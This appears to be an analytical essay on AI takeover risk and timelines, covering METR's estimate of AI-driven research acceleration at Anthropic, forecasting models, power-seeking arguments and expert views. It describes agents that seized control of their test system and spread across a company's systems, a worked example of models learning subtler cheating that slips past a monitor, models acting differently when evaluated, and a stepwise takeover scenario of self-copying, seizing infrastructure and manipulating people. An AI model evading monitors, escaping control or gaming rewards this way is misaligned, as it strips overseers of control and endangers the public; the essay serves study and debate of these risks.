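The best direct evidence on step 2 is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the conditions of the assessment. METR put the equivalent of two or three full-time researchers on the project between 12 August and 29 October. It held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

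To measure progress, METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. It compared how fast the score had grown before and after October 2025:

acceleration = growth per year since October 2025 ÷ growth per year before

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the report's result as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. After considering the other evidence, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3.

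METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, "perhaps" 80%, but that other causes played a large part in late 2025. It saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months. That finding is uncertain because METR's view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. METR says it is not confident about the finding in its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German.

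The figure of 1.9 depends on how the benchmarks are analysed and which models are included. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other methods of analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR suggests that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's older scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the older scores were too low, part of the measured acceleration did not happen.

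The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that with released models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and otherwise continued at the old rate. A single jump would be poor evidence of a feedback loop. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes this reading hard to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October.

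METR lists reasons why its estimate of the effect may be too high or too low. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the index favours tasks that are easy to verify, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make normal progress afterwards look fast. But the index has also sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

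The most serious limitation is that outsiders can't check the conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts this in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He says revealing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap.

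Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to look fast, but its own publications erred towards understating its speed. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, and that one of its indicators implied 1.97. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

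Step 2 is the claim that AI will do most AI research, and the report doesn't show that this has happened. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and much less by working alone. McCandlish adds that, according to METR, AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. The report is good evidence that AI already speeds up AI research and weaker evidence about how soon it can replace researchers.

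### How much faster AI makes a researcher

If AI caused most of the acceleration, it must have made researchers much faster, but the direct evidence on this is poor. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

METR regards these polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and criticised its small sample and the framing of its questions, noting that people find it hard to judge such things accurately. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools they used are long out of date, but people's judgement of their own speed has probably not improved as much as the tools have.

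Output is a slightly more objective measure. Anthropic said that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, calculates that this implies researchers were more than twice as productive overall, even though coding is only part of the job. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, which is doubtful if AI writes longer programs for the same purpose. Others at METR disagree with him.

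A better measure of AI's usefulness to a company is what the company would give up to keep it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses this idea to define a fourfold "serial labor acceleration". At that level, a company would be just as well off if it lost all its AI but every technical employee could do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the July break-in, thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful at the time.

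### The computing power that experiments use

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings but later changed his mind. His main objection is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to train the final model. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model of Greenblatt's in which

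software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Doubling the compute for experiments multiplies software progress by 2^0.45 = 1.37. Overall progress speeds up less, because part of it comes from training compute. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that overall progress is multiplied by 1.24, without any contribution from AI.

He has no figures for Anthropic's experiments. He infers that their compute has probably grown faster than before, because a company whose researchers become more productive has every reason to give them more to work with. If labour and compute both grow x-fold, then

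x^0.55 × x^0.45 = x

and labour accounts for 55% of the gain, measured in doublings. Applied to METR's 80%, that leaves AI responsible for about 44% of the acceleration. This is only a rough version of the calculation, but it fits Tadepalli's conclusion that the share is below half.

The same formula lets him test the staff polls. His explainer had found that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, this would be enough for a speed-up of about 1.6 in overall progress. To find how much compute such a company could lose without slowing down, set the two effects equal:

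7^(0.55 ÷ 0.45) = 10.8

It could manage with less than a tenth of its compute for experiments. In other words, Anthropic would rather lose 91% of that compute than its best AI, which Tadepalli finds hard to believe. OpenAI did ask its researchers a question like this. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2:

(1 ÷ 0.7)^(0.45 ÷ 0.55) = 1.34

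So the latest AI makes those researchers only about 1.3 times as fast as GPT-5.2 does. This comparison leaves out any speedup from GPT-5.2 itself, but OpenAI released that model in December 2025, so it covers roughly the period in which METR found the acceleration. OpenAI may also gain less from AI than Anthropic does.

The public version of the November report doesn't answer this objection. It mentions compute for experiments only as a possible bottleneck. METR may also have considered it as a cause in the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

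If Anthropic bought more compute for experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI was partly responsible for that growth too. The distinction still matters for a forecast, because a company can't expand its supply of chips ahead of trend forever. An acceleration that depends on compute will therefore fade sooner than one that comes from better AI.

### The AI Futures Project's model

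The AI Futures Project used METR's findings to make dated forecasts. Its forecasting model starts from effective compute, the computing power that goes into an AI system, adjusted for improvements in method. As effective compute grows, AI automates more of the coding and gets better at choosing which experiments to run, an ability the forecasters call research taste. Both speed up research, which makes effective compute grow faster.

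The model has several milestones on the way to superintelligence:

- **Automated coder.** The leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI researcher (SAR).** A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers in the world without AI.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI).** The AI matches or exceeds top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

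The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts repeatedly. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the group's current model, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. These dates hardly changed in August.

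The group's forecasts changed a great deal on 10 November, five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows AI progress much. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

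Based on METR's report, the forecasters say that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. One simple way to get this figure is to take 80% of the extra 0.9, which is 0.72, and add it to 1. They point out that speeding up progress by this much is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. By Greenblatt's formula, researchers would have to be 1.7^(1 ÷ 0.55) = 2.6 times as fast to produce this speedup, even if software were the only source of progress.

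They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend how much faster AI company staff say AI makes them | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit to research from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
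| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods are less independent than they look in the table. Most use either METR's estimate or self-reports by AI company staff, so a mistake in those would shift several dates at once. Davidson's model also assumes a "software-only singularity", in which AI's improvements to its own software help it make further improvements without extra chips. Whether that can happen is one of the main points in dispute. When the forecasters added the condition that AI was speeding up progress only 1.2-fold in May, the full model gave a later date than February.

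The full model had not expected a result like METR's. Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Someone who believed that should also have asked how likely METR was to report such a figure by mistake. If METR had a 50% chance of reporting it when it was true and a 10% chance when it wasn't, then

(0.04 × 0.5) ÷ (0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 17%

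The 50% and 10% are only illustrations. The forecasters mostly concluded that their model was wrong, which is reasonable, since other evidence supported the same conclusion. Mowshowitz mentions that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in September. But the forecasters wrote quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they say they reached no firm conclusion about what was wrong with the model. Their forecast moved by more than a year within three months, so it may well move again.

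Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes the same evidence seriously but expects less progress. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

The group has also tried to forecast from revenue, on the idea that customers pay more for AI that does more. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Combined growth can rise like this without either company speeding up, because the faster-growing company makes up a larger share of sales each year. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company has 90% of sales and grows 3.5-fold a year while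 the other has 10% and grows tenfold, their combined growth rises from 4.2-fold to 5.1-fold to 6.6-fold over three years.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Step 3 requires that AI speed up research and that each improvement make the next one come sooner. The second requirement is where recursive self-improvement might fail. In September 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam was still asking where the intelligence explosion was.

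Two things happen when AI's contribution to research doubles. Research gets faster, and the next doubling gets harder because researchers have already used the easier ideas. So

time for the next doubling = time for the last one × (how much harder it is ÷ how much faster research is)

If research speeds up more than the problems get harder, each doubling takes less time than the last. Otherwise each takes longer, unless people add more chips or staff. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months. The last column uses Greenblatt's formula with compute for experiments held fixed, so twice the labour makes research only 2^0.55 = 1.46 times as fast.

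| How much harder each doubling is | If research becomes twice as fast each time | If compute for experiments stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 12, 7.8, 5.1, 3.3 months | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.4 months |
| 1.8 times | 12, 10.8, 9.7, 8.7 months | 12, 14.8, 18.1, 22.3 months |

In the bottom right-hand corner, AI speeds up research a good deal, but the feedback loop still weakens over time. A company in that position could double its progress in one year, as Anthropic seems to have done, and then slow down once it could no longer add chips. It therefore matters a great deal how much of the acceleration came from compute.

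METR's report answers only part of this objection. The report makes it hard to argue that AI has no noticeable effect on AI research, and METR sees a substantial risk that further advances will speed up progress even more. But one year of data can't show how much harder each improvement is than the last, and the absence of a bottleneck over the next 12 months would mean only that progress continues. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

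Tadepalli sees Google DeepMind's recovery as some evidence against a strong loop. Many people, including him, thought the company had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic, which had better internal models to help with their research. If such models were decisive, the leaders should have pulled further ahead. Instead, Google's Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon have done very well on benchmarks. This weakens the idea that a small lead will grow by itself. However, catching up is often easier than leading, and the other two companies may not have released their most advanced models.

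### From AI research to every other field

Even if the loop does sustain itself and a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, people who expect AGI late doubt that its skill at AI research will carry over to fields where data are scarce or success is hard to define. The AI Futures Project's model treats top-expert-dominating AI as simply the next milestone of AI research. Tadepalli objects that this assumes the skill will carry over, which is the point in dispute. METR's report is not evidence for or against this assumption, because METR studied how AI speeds up AI research.

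AI companies can improve a system that writes code mostly with code and computers, which they have in abundance. To improve one that runs a hospital or negotiates a treaty, they need records of how past hospital decisions and negotiations turned out, and few of those exist in a form that a model can learn from. Better models might reduce the number of clinical trials needed, but they can't make a five-year trial finish sooner.

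The reply is that a superhuman AI researcher would work on this weakness. Patel argues that AI that can't learn from little data might still invent AI that can. But a forecast for 2027 then depends on a discovery that nobody has made yet, and leaves only the months between the first milestone and the end of the year to make it. Forecasts of when the superhuman AI researcher will arrive have much better evidence than forecasts of when the top-expert-dominating AI will.

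### Where an ant's abilities matter

An ant's ability to find its way home or cross rough ground hardly matters for step 1, because a model can complete METR's computer-based tasks without it.

Most of the six abilities are irrelevant to step 2 as well. People build, power and repair the data centres where AI research takes place, so a system that does this research doesn't have to find its own fuel or look after a body. It may have to work with others, but hundreds of agents in the July break-in already divided up work among themselves. Learning from few trials matters more. A model can repeat a small experiment thousands of times, but a company can afford only a few of its largest training runs each year. Judging what to try next from so few results is a large part of research taste.

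The ability to learn efficiently matters most in step 3, where many fields offer only small amounts of data that is slow and expensive to collect. If machines still learn less efficiently than animals, that is a reason to doubt that AI will move rapidly from AI research to everything else, but almost no reason to doubt that it will speed up AI research. Even in step 3, the ant's physical skills matter less, because the definition of top-expert-dominating AI covers only cognitive tasks, and a company that needed laboratory data could pay people to do the physical work.

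## From superhuman AI to takeover

An AI system that beat top experts at nearly all cognitive work would take over only if it had aims that conflicted with what people want, acted on them and won. Whether it arrives in 2027 or 2057 doesn't settle any of this. When AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be are therefore separate questions, although people often treat an early date as a prediction of disaster and a late one as a reason to relax.

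Mowshowitz also distinguishes several events in an AI takeover: AI gains certain abilities, it changes the physical world, people no longer take part in AI research, human decisions can no longer change the outcome, AI is visibly in charge, and everyone is dead. Years could pass between any two of these, and some may never happen.

### Why a capable AI might seek power

A system's intelligence doesn't determine its goals. A chess program looks for moves that lead to positions with a high score. If a programmer multiplies the score by −1, the same program will search just as deeply for a way to get itself checkmated. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea the orthogonality thesis. It implies that making an AI cleverer won't automatically give it good goals, but not that its goals will be bad.

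Most goals are also easier to achieve with more power. Imagine that an AI could bring about any of ten outcomes. If people switch it off, it gets one of them, and if it stays on, it can choose among the other nine. If somebody picked its goal at random, each outcome would be equally likely to be its favourite, so

chance that it prefers to stay on = 9 ÷ 10 = 90%

Money, computing power and freedom from supervision keep options open in the same way. But developers don't pick an AI's goals at random. They train for particular behaviour, which can include accepting being switched off. An AI that only wants to finish a report also has little use for large amounts of money or computing power. The calculation explains why an ambitious AI with the wrong goals would be dangerous, but it doesn't give a reason to expect ambition in the first place.

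In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that developers can't choose an AI's goals precisely, because they train these systems instead of writing them line by line. They compare training to evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but people ended up liking sweetness and now satisfy the craving with sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence's goals to differ at least that much from what it was trained for, and expect it to use up what people need to live while pursuing them.

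In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky and Soares, describe human extinction as the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like today's methods. They also say they would be only moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. So their warning would apply equally to AI that arrived in the 2040s, unless someone had found better methods by then.

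One weakness of the comparison with evolution is that developers can test a model and retrain it if they dislike what they find, whereas evolution involved no inspection of our ancestors' brains and no foresight about sweeteners. An LLM also learns much of its behaviour from human writing, which contains human values. Even if its goals are slightly wrong, the result need not be fatal.

Paul Christiano doubts that testing and retraining will be enough. He helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings, later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. In *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board* (2026), he argues that companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to resist human control, gather resources and hide what they have done. According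 to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), which reproduces his November lectures in Toronto, when developers penalise models for cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model works honestly in 90% of its attempts, cheats crudely in 9% and cheats subtly in 1%. Honest work succeeds 10% of the time. A monitor catches 95% of the crude cheating but only 5% of the subtle cheating, and every cheat it misses earns the reward. If training again favours each method in proportion to how often it earns the reward, the result is this:

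| | Attempts that cheat | Attempts the monitor catches |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 8.6% |
| After round 1 | 13% | 4.6% |
| After round 2 | 51% | 3.6% |
| After round 3 | 91% | 4.6% |

Developers who saw only the last column would think they had roughly halved the problem. In practice they would also improve the monitor, and honest work would succeed more often as the model got better. The example also concerns only cheating, and a model that cheats to get a high score won't necessarily try to take over the world. 80,000 Hours reports that Christiano considers the July break-in at Hugging Face close to the pattern of a takeover attempt, but that the agents did not yet treat people as obstacles and were not trying to take over completely.

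### Carlsmith's calculation

In a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith considered AI systems with advanced abilities that make plans and understand how having power over people would help them. He divided the whole argument into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming that all the earlier steps had happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
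|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 0.65 |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 0.80 |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 0.40 |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 |
| This grows until people have permanently lost nearly all their power | 0.40 |
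| The result is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 0.95 |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%

Someone who thinks AGI is far off would mainly change the first factor. With a 5% chance that such systems are feasible by 2070,

0.05 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.004, or about 0.4%

The risk by 2070 becomes 13 times smaller. But the other five factors still multiply to 7.9%, which is the risk if such AI becomes feasible. If AGI is far off, the danger therefore mostly comes later. It might also be smaller, because researchers would have longer to work on safety. For example, if the extra decades halved the third factor to 0.20, the risk once such AI was feasible would fall to about 4%.

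In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He must have become more worried about at least one of the later steps, because expecting AI sooner would raise the total to only 7.9%, even if the first factor were 100%.

Small changes to the six factors add up, so adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the result from 5% to 12%. Reviewers who went through the same steps reached very different estimates. Soares put the risk at 77% or more, while the philosopher David Thorstad put it at 0.00002%. The calculation is useful for finding where people disagree, but not for determining who is right.

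### What Christiano said in November 2026

Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them, even the US president, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. His most specific figures come from Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview of 16 November in which he spoke as a private citizen. The table includes only figures in his own words.

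| Date in 2026 | What he said | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 4% risk of losing control | One year | All things considered |
| September | 15% risk of losing control | Three years | All things considered |
| 9 November | "High risk" of takeover | Three years | Realistic policies |
| 9 November | "Something like a coin flip" | None given | Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can |
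| 16 November | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" of takeover | One year | None stated |
| 16 November | Significantly more than 10% | One year | Full speed, without precautions that would slow developers much |
| 16 November | "Maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence | One year | No slowing |

The last row is about how soon superintelligence might exist, not about takeover. The two kinds of figure fit together roughly. If takeover within the year requires superintelligence, and superintelligence that developers build in a hurry takes over half the time, then

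1/3 × 1/2 = 17%

which is significantly more than 10%.

It is less clear how much his estimate for the coming year has risen since September. A risk of 4% is four times 1%, while 10% is only two and a half times 4%, so by ratio his estimate was already "more like" 10%. He has definitely become more worried, though. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he said he had raised his estimate of the chance that AI progress keeps accelerating from 50% to about two thirds in two months, based on evidence he has little confidence in, including METR's report on Anthropic.

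He told Patel that the risk was severe "even over the next 6-12 months". That range is approximate, since BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he said "six to 18 months" in his second lecture. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes his estimate for the coming year as "maybe 20 percent", but that figure covers a wider set of events, including collateral damage that keeps people from going about their lives.

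What could happen in so short a time? Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises the scenario that Christiano described to Patel:

1. AI takes over most AI research at a leading company and improves very fast.
2. A group of agents inside the company gains control of its computers, as the July agents gained control of the system that ran their test.
3. The agents copy themselves to computers outside the company.
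4. Billions of copies take control of infrastructure that depends on the internet.
5. They overthrow the government.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, largely agrees with the warning but says the scenario could stop at several points. The agents might get their reward and lose interest in controlling anything else, they might decide that the risks were too great, or people might notice in time. He suspects the disagreement is largely about whether people could recover from an incident like July's if the agents were far more capable.

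The first step is the least certain to happen in so short a time. It requires the feedback between AI and AI research to become very strong within months, and there is still little evidence that it will. The second and third steps have partial precedents from July, but people stopped the agents then. Christiano says he has no quantitative model and that any number is a subjective opinion. His figures show that a careful, well-informed person is alarmed, but they aren't measurements.

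### Whether takeover needs a body

The argument from the ant might still be relevant here, since machines that can't feed, repair or defend themselves in the physical world may seem unlikely to take it over. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, made a similar argument in *Why I’m Not Worried About A.I. Killing Everyone* (Slate, 2023). Intelligence helps, he wrote, but controlling the world also takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and a rogue AI would start with none of them. He therefore wanted people to protect power plants and factories from hackers and to be careful about deploying robots and military drones.

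AI does depend on people in the way he describes. They mine the metals, make the chips, and run the power stations and the grid. If a superintelligence killed everyone tomorrow, its data centres would stop soon afterwards. It would also need to run experiments to develop a new weapon or a better robot, and some of those take months however fast it thinks.

But it is possible to control others while depending on them completely, as some ants do. Workers of the genus *Polyergus* have jaws suited to fighting but not to work in the nest, and they can't feed themselves. They raid the nests of other ants and carry off the pupae. When the captives emerge as adults, they gather food, look after the young and feed their captors. *Polyergus* colonies thrive even though their workers rate poorly as self-sufficient agents by the standard of the six abilities.

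An AI could try to get people to do its physical work by paying, deceiving or threatening them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that an AI with a physical task needs either robots or people who will work for it. Paying people is the easiest method, because someone paid to repair a generator may never ask who sends the money. For a while, the AI could probably also count on people continuing to do their jobs.

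Unlike captive ants, people can work out who they are working for and stop, so for a takeover to last, the AI would have to prevent them from acting together. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano, in his second lecture, said an AI system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting aims off against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, people in the street might not know whether AI was the problem or the government was abusing its power.

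Cutting the power to one building wouldn't help much if the AI had already copied itself elsewhere. The weights of a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, take up a terabyte. Over an ordinary fast connection of one gigabit per second,

8 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

The copy would still need expensive chips to run on, which limits where it could hide.

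People would lose this leverage if machines could keep the whole industrial system running by themselves. In Asterisk's debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the July break-in, uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI that has the factories, mines, chip plants and robots to carry on without human help. She thinks it is close, while her opponent, Lee, thinks it may never happen.

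In an interview that Rodriguez summarises, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project imagines companies converting car factories to make robots. A superintelligence in a data centre would control the robots. Until there were enough robots, the superintelligence could coach unskilled workers through construction jobs over the phone.

The number of robots might not be the main obstacle. The world makes about 90 million vehicles a year. If the same factories could make one robot per vehicle, and each robot worked three shifts a day, a year's output would do the work of 270 million people. Roughly half a billion people work in manufacturing, so about two years of production could replace them. This estimate is very generous, because it assumes that factories can switch over quickly and that the robots work as well as people. In 2026 the best general-purpose models still often failed to pick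 up objects. If Lee is right that self-sufficient AI is far off, the reason will probably be limited dexterity and practical know-how more than limited production capacity.

An AI could therefore take over without an ant's physical skills, as long as people provide the labour. To do without people permanently, it would need machines that together had many of those skills. This makes early extinction less likely than early loss of control, because an AI with any foresight would keep people alive until it could replace their labour. In a story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an AI works through human helpers at first, and people remain useful to it until robots can do their jobs.

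### Sceptics about speed and danger

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the whole picture. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can keep under control, and that it will change society over decades. They still think it is important, and compare it to electricity. After researchers invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, customers have to adopt them, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers.

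Narayanan and Kapoor think the slow adoption of AI makes takeover less likely. They argue that companies won't let an AI run anything important until it has proved reliable in smaller jobs, and that a system that pursues its goals in dangerous ways should fail early, when it can do little harm. They also argue that safety doesn't have to depend on giving an AI perfect goals, because engineers can limit its access, monitor it and build in ways to shut it down, as they do with other risky machines. Finally, they predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

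These are good reasons to expect hospitals and banks to change slowly, but AI companies don't have to wait for customers. In July, OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so nobody had adopted them. A small trial may also fail to reveal an AI's dangerous goals if the AI realises it is being tested. According to Gibbs, Christiano says that models already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants. An AI that needs people's help can also pay them, so it doesn't have to persuade them to act against their own interests.

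In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed the disagreement in a joint statement with Kokotajlo and others from the AI Futures Project. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. Much of their remaining disagreement is about when, or whether, such systems will exist.

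Williams, who counts Narayanan among the responsible sceptics, starts from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The superintelligence perspective predicts the largest and fastest transformation in human history within a few years, and events like that almost never happen. This is a sensible starting point, but evidence can still raise a low probability substantially. Someone who gives the perspective a 1% chance of being right, then sees evidence ten times as likely if it is right as if it is wrong, should move to about 9%. Few people would ignore a 9% chance of a change that big.

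Williams would probably agree, since he admits that none of the sceptical arguments he knows of is conclusive and thinks governments and others should give this a lot of weight. He accepts the direction of the three claims and doubts only the speed and scale they predict. But the claims are about what AI will be able to do and how much it will change, so they could all be true even if AI's goals don't conflict with ours.

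Gary Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who warned that AGI was imminent and dangerous wanted to slow AI down but sped it up. He thinks they gave AI companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that LLMs were essential to national survival. He connects this to a dispute in which the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, pressed Anthropic to allow uses of its AI that the company had refused, and then signed a contract with OpenAI instead. He also worries that people won't listen to warnings when real AGI arrives.

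Some of this is plausible, because a technology that might overthrow governments also sounds like one that governments should own. But it is hard to know how much difference the warnings made, because companies were also spending heavily on AI to serve paying customers. Bad effects wouldn't make the warnings false, and Marcus doesn't claim they would. He writes that society should work much harder on AI safety even if it has 10 to 20 years. According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, he thinks AI could worsen serious risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but sees no credible scenario in which humanity dies out soon.

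### Four combinations of date and danger

Christiano and Mowshowitz think AGI could be both near and dangerous. Prakash Narayanan, a podcast host (not Arvind Narayanan), thinks it is near but doesn't threaten humanity's survival. In Shapira's November 2026 interview, *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, he expects recursive self-improvement within a year but puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He argues that no single AI can take control of the future, because there will be many competing AI systems and somebody has to pay for every data centre.

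Competition might well prevent one AI from taking over, but it wouldn't guarantee that people kept any power, because competing AI systems could still leave people with less and less to offer. His argument also doesn't justify a probability of exactly zero. In the same interview, he accepts that all biological creatures might die, and rules out only the death of all humans.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, thinks the danger lies in AI that doesn't exist yet. In Shapira's *AI Genius Returns To Warn Of "Ruthless Sociopathic AI"*, he discusses future AI that works more like a brain. Today's LLMs learn most of their behaviour by imitating people, which may be why they usually seem friendly. Brain-like AI would learn mostly by finding out which actions bring it reward. People learn partly this way too, but they also have social instincts, such as caring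 what others think of them, and Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to build those into a machine. He expects such an AI to be ruthless by default.

He doesn't have a firm date for AGI, and calling it "far" may be misleading. In a 2025 essay, he argued that once somebody found the key idea, getting from a weak system to superintelligence might take surprisingly little further research and computing power. If he is right, AGI could look distant until shortly before it arrives. His view also gives people a reason not to find the ant reassuring. Animals learn from their own experience and act on their own drives, and if that is what machines lack, adding it could make them dangerous.

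Yann LeCun thinks human-level AI is still some way off and isn't worried about takeover. In 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that warnings that AI threatens humanity were "complete B.S." Like Byrnes, he thinks LLMs are the wrong kind of system and that a better one would pursue objectives. He expects engineers to build in objectives that keep it safe and obedient. He also thinks the desire to dominate evolved in social animals, so machines needn't have it.

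However, an AI could seek power without a desire to dominate, if power were useful for something else it wanted. In 2023 Byrnes examined LeCun's proposed AI design and found that its safety depended on a part LeCun had not worked out, the built-in objectives meant to make the AI care about people. LeCun regards working them out as ordinary engineering, like making jet engines reliable, while Byrnes considers it an unsolved scientific problem.

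## Expert surveys and the record of past predictions

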